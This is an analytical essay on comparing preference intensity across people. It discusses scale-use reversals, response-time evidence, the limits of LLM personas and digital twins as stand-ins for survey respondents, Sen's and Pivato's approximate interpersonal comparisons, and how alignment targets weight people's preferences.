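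Replacing each person's happiness h with −e^(−2h) keeps everyone in the same order and fits the same survey answers, but the averages become about −0.75 for North and −0.77 for South, so North is now happier on average. On the new scale, a small improvement at the lower boundary counts about seven times as much as the same improvement at the upper one. We can't tell from the survey which scale is right. A transformation of this kind can reverse the ranking whenever the two standard deviations differ, as they almost always do.

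Bond and Lang reversed standard findings in nine areas of happiness research using transformations they consider plausible. Their tests also consistently rejected the assumption that groups share a reporting function. In the earlier draft, they discussed tying the happiness scale to an outcome, as one might with job departures, but warned that the conclusions could depend on the outcome chosen. For example, a scale based on suicide might rank two groups differently from a scale based on another outcome.

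The more curved people's scales are, the more damaging the objection is. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, asked 1,127 people in the US and UK to place the numbers from 0 to 10 on a line according to how they had used them to rate their lives. They score each response from 0, when all the gaps are equal, to 1, when a single gap takes up the whole range. The average was about 0.17 in their preferred analysis, which they describe as mildly non-linear. That seems a little generous, since numbers placed at random would average only about 0.3. The task also assumes that people know how they use a scale.

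Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed 73 published papers on well-being. About a quarter of the results could change sign under a plausible curve, and about 60% could if any curve was allowed. The relative sizes of effects were less robust, and the estimated trade-off between unemployment and income could vary substantially even under plausible curves.

### What a quick answer reveals

Response times can show how happiness is distributed within an answer. In 1931, Kellogg found that people pick out the brighter of two lights faster when the difference in brightness is larger. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, apply this idea to surveys. Someone who is very happy should say "happy" quickly, while someone who is only just happy enough to give that answer should hesitate. In their model, the response time is

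t = c(|h − τ|),

where h is the person's happiness, τ is the boundary between "unhappy" and "happy", and c is a function that falls as the distance between them grows.

Suppose we ask 100 people in North and 100 in South whether they are happy or unhappy, and count the answers as they come in.

| Time allowed | "Happy" in North | "Happy" in South | "Unhappy" in North | "Unhappy" in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
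| 2 seconds | 10 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 seconds | 30 | 45 | 30 | 20 |
| No limit | 50 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

To say "happy" within 2 seconds, a person's happiness must be at least a certain distance above the boundary. We don't know that distance, but if c and τ are the same for everyone, more people in South than in North are at least that happy. If South has more "happy" answers and fewer "unhappy" ones at every time limit, it has at least as large a share of people above every level of happiness. Then no relabelling that preserves the order can make North happier on average, so Bond and Lang's reversal is impossible. A weaker condition is enough to rank only the averages, if speed depends on distance in the same way for both answers. At every time limit, South's lead in "happy" answers must be at least as large as any lead it has in "unhappy" ones.

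Liu and Netzer recruited about 8,000 Americans online and asked them seven questions about topics such as happiness, trust and attitudes to risk. Each answer led to a follow-up question. For example, people who chose "rather happy" were asked whether they were very or moderately happy. In all 28 comparisons, people who gave the more extreme follow-up answer had answered the first question faster on average, and 25 of the differences were significant at the 1% level.

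With two answer options, the researchers could rank the groups' averages with high confidence in every comparison of risk attitudes, job satisfaction and social life. They often couldn't do this for patience, and the results for overall happiness were mixed. With three options, they could never rank the groups, because a quick answer in the middle category doesn't show which boundary the person is closer to. They therefore suggest that two options may be better than several when response times are available.

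The method can also help test whether an extra dollar adds less happiness for richer people or only raises their ratings less, which ratings alone left open. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) did this in *Time is Knowledge*, using response times from the same survey. They could not reject the hypothesis that extra income adds less happiness as people get richer, but clearly rejected the opposite hypothesis.

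### Whether speed means the same for everyone

Response times are even more useful for preferences, because the boundary between choosing A and choosing B is indifference. At that point the difference in utility is zero for everyone, whereas people may disagree about where "happy" begins. Suppose Ana takes 4 seconds to choose A and Ben takes 2 seconds to choose B. If stronger preferences speed up choices in the same way for both, Ben's preference is stronger and B has the larger total utility.

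For a whole population, Liu and Netzer draw on a result by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer. Under this result, the average preference favors x over y if, at every time limit, at least as many people have chosen x as y. In the earlier example, four of the six citizens preferred x by 5 units and two preferred y by 40. The two with strong preferences would answer first, so y would lead 2–0 before x won 4–2. The test would be inconclusive, which is better than wrongly favoring x, as the vote share does. If the four had the strong preferences instead, x would lead throughout and the test would correctly favor it.

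This method is suited to groups because individual response times are very noisy. Ben, for example, might have answered first because Ana's phone rang. In Liu and Netzer's regressions, the extremity of the follow-up answer explained only about half a percent of the variation in response times.

People also differ in how quickly they read and click. Liu and Netzer correct for this by dividing each person's response time on the question of interest by their response time on a question about marital status, where answers don't vary in intensity. If Ben takes twice as long as Ana on every question, the factor of two cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if he is careful only with difficult questions. Liu and Netzer accept that their method can fail when groups differ in how much attention they give to a complex question but not to a simple one.

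The correction doesn't remove differences in sensitivity either. Suppose Ana feels everything twice as strongly as Ben, but how fast each of them answers depends on how strong a preference is by their own standards. A preference of 40 units then takes her as long as one of 20 units takes him. If they give their marital status equally fast, their corrected times will also be equal, and we would wrongly treat the two preferences as equally strong. The bridging assumption here is that equal corrected times mean equal intensities.

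Liu and Netzer also have a test that lets the relation between speed and intensity differ between groups. If South gives at least as many "happy" as "unhappy" answers within every time limit, and the reverse is true in North, then South's average is at or above the boundary and North's is at or below it. For happiness, this still requires both groups to put the boundary in the same place, and Bond and Lang's rejections of a common reporting function make that doubtful. For preferences, the shared boundary is not in doubt, but the test would show only that one group prefers A on average and the other prefers B. To learn which group cares more, we would again have to assume something about how their speeds compare.

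## Whether an anchor found in people carries over to personas

Suppose researchers adopt a bridging assumption for people, such as that a dollar matters equally to everyone. Ana rates A 20 points above B and would pay $200 to get A instead of B, so each of her points is worth $10. Ben rates B 10 points above A and would pay $400 to get B instead, so each of his points is worth $40. Measured in dollars, B wins by $200.

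Suppose we replace Ana and Ben with personas that reproduce their ratings exactly. If the language model has learned only what people pay per point on average, it will price both personas' points at $25. Ana's persona would pay $500 for A and Ben's would pay $250 for B, so A wins by $250. The ratings and the average exchange rate are right, but the personas don't reproduce the difference between $10 and $40 per point, which was the reason for asking about prices.

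### What a persona has to reproduce

The anchor carries over to a persona only if the persona matches the person's ratings, the person's prices and the relation between them. Suppose Ben rates two further pairs of outcomes 5 and 15 points apart, and would pay $200 and $600 respectively, which is $40 per point. A persona that gives the same gaps but would pay $600 for the smaller one and $200 for the larger one matches Ben's average gap and average price. But it values a point at $120 in the first pair and about $13 in the second, so it is badly misleading about what Ben's points are worth.

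The match also has to hold for outcomes the researchers did not use to build the persona, because a model with Ben's ratings and prices in its prompt can repeat them.

A designer could instead take the $40 from Ben himself and use the persona only to predict his ratings of new outcomes. This is a sensible shortcut because the anchor then comes from a person, but converting the ratings to dollars also multiplies the persona's errors. A 5-point error becomes a $50 error for Ana and a $200 error for Ben, so errors matter most for people who use little of the scale. The errors are also unlikely to be random. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), for instance, found that models used fewer response categories than people on 75% to 99% of items, depending on the dataset.

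The shortcut also requires Ben to be a real person. The citizens in Mazeika and colleagues' simulated assembly are demographic profiles not based on particular people, and we can infer little from such a profile about how someone uses a scale.

### Why a persona's own price is not an independent anchor

Asking a persona what it would pay doesn't give it the reason to name an honest price that people had in the Zurich pain experiments, where a computer carried out one of their choices. A persona that offers $200 has no less money afterwards, even if it is told that the payment is real. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) examines digital twins, which are personas built from a particular person's data, and notes that they answer without bodily stakes, motivational pressure or the effort of deliberation. In its tests of judgement, the twins behaved more like the rational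 agents of economic theory than like people.

The persona's price also comes from the same model as its rating. Suppose the model overestimates by e how much Ben prefers B, whose true intensity is d. With stretcher b and marginal utility of money m, the persona's rating gap is b·(d + e) and its price is (d + e)/m. Dividing one by the other gives

b·(d + e) ÷ [(d + e)/m] = b·m.

The error cancels, so a persona's ratings and prices can agree perfectly while both are wrong about Ben. The same division is useful with the real Ben because b and m are then facts about him, whereas for the persona they are whatever the model associates with someone of his description.

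A persona's price can still be a prediction of what the person would pay. Several researchers have checked such predictions against people's choices.

### Choices between described options

In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two described options, such as two political candidates or two housing developments, whose features the researchers vary at random. The effect of a feature is how much more often people choose an option that has it. If price is one of the features, the choices also imply a willingness to pay. In the usual model, the chance of choosing an option rises with

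β·(w·x − m·price),

where x is the feature, w is how much the person wants it and β is how sharply choices follow utilities. A price of w/m exactly offsets one unit of the feature. β has dropped out, so a persona that chooses more consistently than its person could still imply the right price. The marginal utility of money has not.

*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) repeated six published conjoint studies, comprising 13 experimental setups, on five language models. Each persona received one real respondent's demographic details and the same pairs of options.

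| What the personas had to match | Result |
|---|---|
| How often each feature appears among the chosen options | Passed in every setup, with every model |
| The choices of the corresponding person | Failed wherever the researchers could test it |
| The direction of each feature's effect | Usually passed or came close |
| The size of each feature's effect | Often failed |
| Effects within subgroups | Weaker and less stable than the overall effects |

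The first test is easier than it sounds. Suppose a feature comes in two versions, and the first appears in 65% of the options people choose. If a persona chose at random, that share would be 50%. On the researchers' main measure, the distance between the two distributions would be about 0.11, which is below their pass mark of 0.3. They also required a high correlation between the shares. That requirement is stricter, but it is easier to meet when features differ in their number of versions, because each of ten versions will make up roughly a tenth of the chosen options whatever people prefer.

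The sizes of the effects matter most for comparing intensities. Hung and colleagues set the limit for average error at 0.05, which is also the median effect in 15 highly cited conjoint experiments. The personas' average error often exceeded this limit, so it was often as large as a typical effect. Switching models also tended to change the estimates by more than sampling error would.

Hung and colleagues chose fairly cheap models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because few researchers can afford the most capable ones for this kind of work. Current models may do better. But the models' training data may have included the published studies. That should have helped the models, so the researchers treat their results for whole populations as an upper bound.

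### Purchases and prices

Early attempts to get prices from language models had uneven results. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, summarise a study by Brand and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 chose between laptops. Its implied willingness to pay for storage and memory was 64% to 90% of people's, but for a built-in projector it was about three times as high. No single correction factor could have fixed all these estimates, because the ratio of the model's values to people's varied more than threefold between features. Further training on human answers considerably reduced the projector error, and GPT-4o's estimates were similar to people's, so the problem is now mostly solved.

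Tigre and Souto's own analysis uses a dataset of 2,058 Americans, each paired with a digital twin played by GPT-4.1-mini. People and twins said whether they would buy each of 40 grocery products at a given price. The twins said yes 43.1% of the time and the people 44.1%, and a twin's answer matched its person's 83.9% of the time. Always predicting that the person would say no would have been right 55.9% of the time. These figures imply that when a twin said yes, its person also did about 82% of the time, compared with 15% when the twin said no.

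This is among the better results for personas, though the people weren't spending money either. Tigre and Souto also calculate calibration slopes, which show how much people's answers rise when their twins' answers rise by one unit. A slope of 1 is ideal. The slopes were 0.80 to 0.93 for the full sample, but only 0.21 to 0.28 when the target population was people with incomes of at least $75,000. This is puzzling because the full-sample analysis found slopes of 0.87 to 0.90 across income groups. Tigre and Souto attribute the fall to differences between the panel and the target population, but changing the mix of people shouldn't affect how well a higher-income person's twin predicts that person. The two analyses presumably calculate the slope from different quantities. The low figures are a good reason to check subgroups, but they aren't a firm estimate of how badly the twins do for them.

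The twins did less well on questions about willingness to pay and willingness to accept, where the rank correlation between their answers and people's was 0.59 to 0.69. The correlation was only 0.34 to 0.50 on questions designed to sway people's estimates with an irrelevant number, because the twins mostly ignored the number. Ignoring it makes a twin worse at predicting the price someone would name, though it might make the twin a better guide to what that person wants.

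Socially approved answers cause another kind of error. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025) compared simulated and human choices between home heating systems. Every simulated distribution differed significantly from the human one, and the models too rarely chose gas boilers or no retrofit. Some models came closer when the prompt included the person's earlier choices. If personas overstate how much people want green heating, they will also overstate what people would pay for it, so comparing a persona's choices with the prices it gives would not expose the error.

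Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, built twins of 200 active members of a Reddit forum about computer monitors, using up to 1,000 posts from each. To test them, they found 163 statements by 85 members that compared two versions of a feature, such as a member's remark that 1440p resolution was enough and 4K overrated. The twin saw only earlier posts and had to predict which version the member preferred. The paper reports an accuracy of 87.73%, but also 149 right answers and 14 wrong ones, which would be 91.4%. (143 right answers would give the reported percentage.)

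Both figures are far above the 50% expected from guessing, although always picking the more popular version would presumably beat guessing too. The test covers which version a member said they preferred, not how strongly, and no member had to buy anything. In a further exercise, the twins chose between complete monitors, but the features did not include price, so willingness to pay cannot be estimated from their choices. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare these choices with those of the real members.

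### Correcting simulated choices with a small human sample

If personas' choices are wrong in a regular way, a little human data may be enough to correct them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Agentic Economic Modeling*, using a large survey where customers chose between four online stores with different delivery terms and one physical store. From 10% of the customers for one product, they learned how people's choices related to the features on offer and to the model's choices, then used that to predict the other 90%'s choices. Compared with using the 10% alone, raw model choices made the estimates of what customers valued slightly worse, while corrected choices made them considerably better.

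The researchers then used a real experiment in which an online retailer had added new features to its fast delivery options in some regions. The table shows the effect on the share of same-day deliveries, in percentage points.

| Source of the estimate | Effect on same-day share |
|---|---|
| People in the 10% of regions used for the correction | −0.57 ± 0.27 |
| People in the remaining regions | −0.60 ± 0.09 |
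| Personas in the remaining regions, reweighted | −0.65 ± 0.10 |
| Personas in the remaining regions, each choice adjusted | −0.39 ± 0.09 |

Reweighting the personas gave nearly the right answer, with a much narrower interval than the small human sample could give alone. Adjusting each choice gave an equally narrow interval around the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues say their intervals don't account for the error from choosing the wrong kind of correction. A company that had run the experiment in only a tenth of its regions would have found it hard to tell which estimate to trust.

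These corrections work well for whole populations but much less well for individuals. In the survey, the model matched a customer's choice 42.8% of the time with no information about the customer, 42.4% with a basic profile, and 52.4% with seven of the customer's earlier choices. Guessing among the five options would match 20% of the time.

It would also be a mistake to read the weights in the reweighting method as intensities. The predicted share for a region is

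share = Σ θᵢ·cᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if persona i chose same-day delivery for a given order and 0 otherwise, and the weights θᵢ add up to 1. The researchers choose the weights that best reproduce people's shares. If one persona gets twice the weight of another, it is more useful for predicting how many people make each choice. This doesn't mean that the people it resembles care twice as much.

### Planting preferences and recovering them

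Nobody knows Ben's true intensities, but researchers can decide what a persona's preferences are supposed to be and see whether its choices reveal them. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three recent models 24 persona profiles that described, in words, how much to care about money, equality and the environment. The personas played three games with a scripted partner. In one they could contribute to a public good, in another they could pay to avert a collective loss, and in the third they shared a resource that could run out. They also answered 15 preference tests, ten of them established ones and five that the researchers designed themselves. The researchers assumed that a persona's utility was proportional to

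θₘ·[(1 − θₐ)·X + θₐ·Y] − θₑq·|X − Y| + θₑₙᵥ·E,

where X is the persona's own earnings, Y is its partner's and E is the effect on the environment. θₘ, θₑq and θₑₙᵥ are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and θₐ is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings. From the choices, they estimated these numbers together with habits such as short-sighted planning and repeating the last move.

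The estimates followed the intended weights closely overall, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the preference tests, but they were less accurate about the exact balance. In the games, the average estimates for money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 were 0.471 and 0.484, so a 1.5-fold difference almost disappeared. These averages mix profiles that differ in other ways, but errors of this size could easily reverse a close comparison such as Ana's and Ben's.

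The estimates also varied with the setting. Personas told to care only about the environment had an average estimated weight of 0.985 in the game about averting a loss, but 0.423 in the game with the shared resource. Their behaviour may really have changed, but protecting that resource can also raise a player's earnings, which makes concern for the environment hard to distinguish from self-interest. Without any persona instructions, the models valued their partner's earnings about as much as their own in the preference tests but hardly at all in the games. A designer who wanted to use a model's choices as an anchor would therefore first have to decide which setting's choices reflect its preferences.

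Even perfectly recovered weights would leave the unit of preference intensity unknown. Abels and colleagues require the weights on money, equality (in absolute value) and the environment to add up to 1, because the weights' overall size can't be separated from how closely choices follow utilities. Two personas with the same priorities would therefore get the same weights even if one felt everything twice as strongly.

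Planted weights therefore test whether the model follows its instructions and whether the researchers' method can recover what they planted, but not whether the weights match anybody's intensity, since no person was involved. They could still be useful for trying out calibration questions. Researchers could tell a persona how much it wants each outcome and instruct it to keep its ratings between 40 and 60, then check whether its ratings of grey circles reveal the planted stretcher. If the method failed this check, researchers would have little reason to trust it in cases where they don't already know the answer.

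### Calibration questions for personas

No published study appears to have used calibration questions or anchoring vignettes to measure how personas use a rating scale. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, and drew some inspiration from King and colleagues' vignettes. Its personas say in words how likely they are to buy a product, and a program converts each answer into ratings by comparing it with fixed reference statements. On 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses, this method achieved 90% of the reliability of people's own repeated answers. But it applies the same rule for turning words into numbers to every persona, so it doesn't measure how Ben's rule differs from Ana's.

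Other studies are similar only in terminology. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gives people and models the same vignettes to compare their social biases. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), "scale anchoring" means labelling the ends of the scale in words. Adding these labels raised the typical correlation between a persona's answers and those of the person it represents from 0.010 to 0.079, which is still close to zero.

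*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) suggests what calibration questions might find. It included 25 personas described as not having used the internet in the past month. They chose the lowest category for 17% of the questions about personal computers, and mostly chose the one above it. The 374 people who reported the same thing about themselves chose the lowest category 78% of the time. The personas may avoid the bottom of the scale, or the model may overestimate the computer skills of people who don't go online. Grey circles would help to separate these explanations, because judging them doesn't depend on beliefs about people's computer skills.

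### A validation that could fail

A better test would collect everything from the same people and then hide most of it from the personas:

1. Several thousand people rate a long list of outcomes, answer calibration questions and make choices with real consequences. The outcomes in these choices have to be deliverable, such as donations to campaigns.
2. The researchers build a persona of each person from half of that person's ratings and nothing else.
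3. Each persona predicts the other half of the ratings, the calibration answers and the choices.
4. The researchers compare the errors between groups, such as rich and poor, large and small stretchers, and people who prefer A and people who prefer B.

Two papers already do parts of this. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) hides a share of people's answers in twelve experimental comparisons and tests whether twins' predictions can make up for the lost precision. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) checks simulated shoppers against purchase records instead of surveys.

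There is good reason to expect the personas to fail on the calibration questions, because one person's ratings aren't enough to separate intensity from scale use. A persona built from ratings can succeed only by relying on what the model has learned about people in general. Some success would be easy, because people with more spread-out ratings also tend to give more spread-out answers to calibration questions. The personas should therefore have to beat a simple formula that predicts the stretcher from the spread of the ratings.

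Personas shouldn't be expected to agree perfectly with the human data, though. Benjamin and colleagues' estimates of individual stretchers were so noisy that even personas with exactly the right stretchers would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with the estimates. Asking people to make the same choices twice would show how much agreement is possible there.

| Held-out ratings | Calibration answers | Real choices | What it would show |
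|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | – | – | The personas don't predict these people, so there is no basis for correcting their ratings |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The personas copy people's numbers but not what the numbers stand for |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The personas could help correct for scale use, but prices and choices must come from people |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The predicted choices are more useful than the ratings, and the designer should use them directly |
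| Right | Right | Right | The personas could replace these measurements for similar people and outcomes |

In any of the successful cases, personas could still rank the options wrongly if their errors differ between groups. Suppose half the population prefers A and would pay $300 on average, while the other half prefers B and would pay $280. If personas underestimate the first group's price by 10% and get the second group's right, they put B ahead by $280 to $270. The average price is wrong by only about 5%, which would count as a good result in most validation studies. Correcting the overall average may not help. Tigre and Souto cite a correction by Krsteski and colleagues that was designed for the whole population and increased the bias for women by 58.5%.

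If the personas passed every test in every group, a designer could use the predicted prices in place of people's own. She would still be assuming that a dollar matters equally to Ana and Ben. If a dollar matters three times as much to Ana as to Ben, A should win, but the predicted prices would put B ahead by $200, as people's own prices did.

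## Averaging when scale differences are known only within limits

The designer may not know whether a dollar matters three times as much to Ana as to Ben, but she can be fairly sure that it doesn't matter a thousand times as much. Limits like this may be enough to decide. At the prices Ana and Ben named, $200 and $400, B wins unless a dollar matters at least twice as much to Ana. If the designer could show that a dollar matters between 0.5 and 1.8 times as much to Ana as to Ben, she could choose B without knowing the exact ratio.

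Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, complained that economists had considered only the cases where welfare is fully comparable between people or not comparable at all. Many ordinary judgements need something in between. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, recalls Sen's question about whether Nero gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. We can answer no without knowing the rate at which to weigh Nero's pleasure against another Roman's grief, because no remotely plausible rate would make the answer yes.

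### Rankings that hold throughout a range

Sen's idea was to replace the single conversion rate with a range of them. Write wᵢ for what one of person i's rating points is worth in a common unit, which is 1/bᵢ if their reporting function is a straight line. A then ranks above B only if

Σ wᵢ·[rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B)] > 0

for every set of weights in the range. If some of the weights favor A and others favor B, the two outcomes stay unranked.

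Set Ana's stretcher to 1 and call Ben's b. A's lead in total utility is then 20 − 10/b.

| Ben's stretcher | Ben's preference for B, in Ana's units | Lead of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

A wins for every value of b between 0.6 and 1.5. If the lower limit drops to 0.4, the question is open, even though most of the range still favors A. Sen's test does not depend on what share of the range favors each option, because no one has assumed that the values are equally likely.

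According to *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009), Sen constructed a series of such rankings. They range from one that places an outcome higher only if nobody disagrees to one that ranks every outcome by total utility. For Ana and Ben, a simple version lets b take any value from 1/k to k. At k = 1 we add up the ratings, and as k grows, the ranking settles fewer disagreements. A stays ahead as long as k is below 2, because Ana's gap is twice Ben's.

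Unranked outcomes aren't tied. Suppose b could be as low as 0.4, and we improve A slightly, so that Ana rates it 81 and Ben rates it 41. Both prefer the new version to A, but at b = 0.4 it still scores 1.5 lower than B. If A and B had been tied, any improvement to A would have made it score higher than B.

An incomplete ranking can still have a winner. Suppose we add a compromise, D, which Ana rates at 75 and Ben at 48. Under D, Ana loses 5 points and Ben gains 8 compared with A, so D beats A if b is below 1.6. Compared with B, Ana gains 15 and Ben loses 2, so D beats B if b is above about 0.13. D therefore beats both for every b from 0.4 to 1.5, although we can't say whether A or B is better.

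Realistic ranges are wide. Most of Benjamin and colleagues' respondents had stretchers between 0.4 and 1.6, a fourfold range. If all we know about Ana and Ben is that they come from this population, Ana would have to prefer A by more than 40 points to outweigh Ben's 10. Testing Ben helps only a little. The typical standard error is 0.27, so if we allow two standard errors either way, his estimated stretcher would have to be above 1.04 to rule out values below 0.5. This also assumes that we know Ana's stretcher.

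The range also needs a bridging assumption, though a weaker one than before. Grey circles can't show how strong Ana's strongest wish is compared with Ben's. The designer could assume that neither is more than 20% stronger than the other, instead of assuming that they are equal. A range of 0.6 to 1.5 from the circles would then widen to 0.5 to 1.8, and A would no longer lead at the lower end.

### Approximate comparisons

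Pivato, a mathematician, starts from comparisons that seem obvious, rather than from weights. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe, while Juan and his family are suffering in a concentration camp, hardly anyone would deny that Zara is better off. If their circumstances are similar, we may be unable to say who is better off. Pivato therefore describes each person by a combination of psychological and physical states, and leaves some pairs of these combinations unranked.

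Pivato imagines a "hedometer", an instrument that would measure anybody's well-being in standard units. Nobody has one, but we can consider all the hedometers that fit what we know, and accept a comparison only if it holds on every one. A jury could replace the hedometers, with each juror having their own view of how people compare. Pivato requires the jury to be unanimous because majority votes could produce circular rankings. But if eleven jurors put Ben's stretcher above 0.6 and one puts it at 0.4, that one juror can block the ranking of A over B.

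Comparisons of levels are enough to approve some policies without adding anything up. Pivato pairs each person who loses from a change with a different person who gains. In each pair, the winner starts no higher than the loser ends up, and ends up at least as high as the loser started, so the winner gains at least as much as the loser loses. This test is very conservative. If a wealthy 51% each lost a little and a destitute 49% each gained a great deal, there would be too few winners to pair with the losers, and the test would be inconclusive.

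Averaging requires comparing gains, which Pivato (2011) treats separately in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*. There, we can say which of two people gains more in some cases but not in others. One policy is better than another if it produces the larger total gain under every utility function that fits the comparisons we accept. These utility functions form a range like Sen's, but this range comes from particular judgements about who gains more.

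In the 2009 paper, Pivato proves that a planner who ranks gambles over social outcomes must agree with the approximate utilitarian ranking wherever it ranks two options, provided the planner respects improvements that benefit everyone, ignores people's identities, and obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about mixing gambles. Rejecting one of the method's verdicts therefore means rejecting at least one of these conditions. Planners who meet them all can disagree only about pairs the method leaves unranked.

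Pivato also summarises work by Baucells and Shapley on how comparisons between pairs of people constrain each other. Suppose one of Ana's points is worth between 1 and 2 of Ben's, and one of Ben's is worth between 1 and 2 of Cara's. Then one of Ana's is worth between 1 and 4 of Cara's, and any range from comparing Ana with Cara directly must be consistent with that. If we knew the exact rate for enough pairs to link everyone in a chain, we would know it for every pair.

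### Ignorance or no fact

List's distinction between underdetermined and indeterminate comparisons also applies to unranked pairs, and Pivato mostly stays neutral about which kind they are. He compares indeterminate pairs to some pairs of distant events in special relativity, for which there is no fact about which event came first.

The difference matters when the range doesn't settle how A and B rank. If a true rate exists but the designer doesn't know it, she can assign probabilities to the possible values and choose the outcome with the higher expected total. Pivato proves that a planner must do this under certain conditions. If there is no true rate, there is nothing to assign probabilities to, and A and B stay unranked.

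However, the option with the higher expected total can depend on whose units we use. Suppose Ben's stretcher is equally likely to be a quarter of Ana's or the same as hers. In Ana's units, his preference for B is worth 40 or 10, an average of 25, and her preference for A is worth 20, so B wins. In Ben's units, his preference is worth 10 and hers is worth 5 or 20, an average of 12.5, so A wins. Pivato's hedometers avoid this problem because they all use the same standard units. A designer without a hedometer has to pick a unit, perhaps that of the average respondent, and justify the choice.

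### Averages over many citizens

Sen's test gets no easier to pass as the population grows if each person's stretcher can be anything within its range. In the worst case for A, all of A's supporters have large stretchers and all of B's have small ones. With stretchers between 0.4 and 1.6, A's supporters would still need more than four times as many points in total as B's. But in a country of millions, such a perfect split would be extremely unlikely unless something caused it.

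Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, works out what happens without such a cause. He treats the number that converts each person's utilities into common units as random, independent of everyone else's, and equal to 1 on average. The planner also sees each person's utilities with a random error that averages zero. She ignores the unknown conversion numbers and picks the option with the highest observed average. The chance that this option falls short of the best one by more than δ is below p if the population is at least

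8·(M²σ_c² + σ_ε²) / (p·δ²).

Here σ_c² and σ_ε² are upper limits on the variances of the conversion numbers and the errors, and M is a limit on the typical size of people's utilities. In Pivato's example, utilities lie between −9 and 9, M is 5, σ_c² is 1 and σ_ε² is 5. With 600,000 voters, the chosen option is 99% certain to be within 0.2 units of the best, which is 1.1% of the range of utilities. Halving that margin would take 2.4 million voters.

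Pivato notes that assuming an average of 1 for everyone loses no generality, because a planner can build any known difference in averages into the utilities beforehand. But the planner can't adjust for a difference she doesn't know about, such as a tendency of B's supporters to understate their preferences.

A large population still simplifies the problem. Suppose 60% of citizens prefer A, by 10 points on average, and 40% prefer B, by 12. Averaged over the whole population, that is 6 points for A and 4.8 for B. If scale use within each group is unrelated to how large a gap people report, individual differences average out. The only unknown left, as with Ana and Ben, is how much a point from B's supporters is worth on average compared with a point from A's. A wins if this ratio is below 1.25, so a range of 0.9 to 1.2 is enough to choose A, while a range of 0.9 to 1.4 leaves the result undecided.

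The range for two large groups can be much narrower than for two individuals. Demographics explained only a small part of the variation in Benjamin and colleagues' stretchers, which suggests that the average stretchers for men and women, or for rich and poor, are fairly close. But supporters of A and B are not demographic groups, and their averages could be far apart if B attracts people who habitually choose the ends of the scale. The designer should therefore compare the two groups' calibration answers directly.

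Pivato's result also requires the errors to be independent, which is a difficulty for personas. If one language model plays 600,000 citizens and overstates everybody's wish for green heating by 5 points, the average will be 5 points too high, and adding personas will make it more precise without removing that error.

### Adopting a conversion rate as a rule

If the range leaves a question open, the designer can still decide it by choosing a conversion rate and stating that choice. She might weight every citizen equally on the grounds that this is a fair way to settle disagreements, without claiming that everyone feels equally strongly.

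The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that all comparisons of welfare between people are value judgements, or in Pivato's summary, "purely normative" and without scientific content. Robbins didn't think economists should therefore avoid them, and later acknowledged that such normative analysis had an important role in economics. On his view, anyone who adds up ratings has to make a value judgement, and a designer who announces her rule is only being open about hers.

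But several rules could count as "equal weight." If Ana and Ben get one vote each, they tie. Counting every rating point equally favors A, counting every dollar equally favors B, and counting every hour of work equally favors A. Each rule treats Ana and Ben alike in some respect, and Caradonna and Raines's theory likewise allowed several units for the same preferences. A designer should commit to one rule before seeing the results and report what the others would have given, because otherwise she could pick whichever rule gives the answer she wants.

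One objection is that a fairness rule doesn't measure what each person would lose. If Ben would be miserable under A and Ana would be mildly disappointed under B, giving them equal weight doesn't make their losses equal, and the designer can't cite the rule as evidence that A does more good. The objection is weaker if there is no fact about whose loss is larger, because then there was nothing to measure. But if there is a fact, a fair rule can choose the outcome that is worse in total. Its defenders would have to say that fairness justifies the extra loss, or that the extra loss is likely to be small.

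The second defence treats the rule as an estimate. Pivato defends the zero-one rule this way, treating the true width of each person's range as an unknown random number. In a large population, the rule should usually pick an option close to the best. This defence fails if the people with the widest ranges mostly want the same thing.

A designer should say whether her rate is an estimate or a rule of fairness, because new evidence affects the two differently. If calibration questions show that Ben uses a third as much of the scale as Ana, a designer who estimated that their points are worth the same was wrong and should change her rate. Someone who gives each citizen the same weight for fairness could accept the finding and change nothing.

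### What a designer can claim for the target

Recent work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human preferences, already leaves a place for such a rule. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe each person's utility by a list of numbers, θₙ, that says how much they care about each feature of a decision. The target is the weighted sum

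Σ wₙ·θₙ,

where the weights wₙ are an input that the designer has to provide. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to find the model behaviour that maximises this sum, and how to add limits on the harm to any person or group. They try the method on real preferences about matters such as kidney allocation and food donations.

Only the product of wₙ and θₙ affects the target. Doubling every number in Ben's list has the same effect as doubling his weight, so equal weights mean little until the designer specifies the lists' unit. In this model, the unit comes from how consistently each person chooses, so more consistent choosers get more influence at the same weight, as they do when we count noticeable differences.

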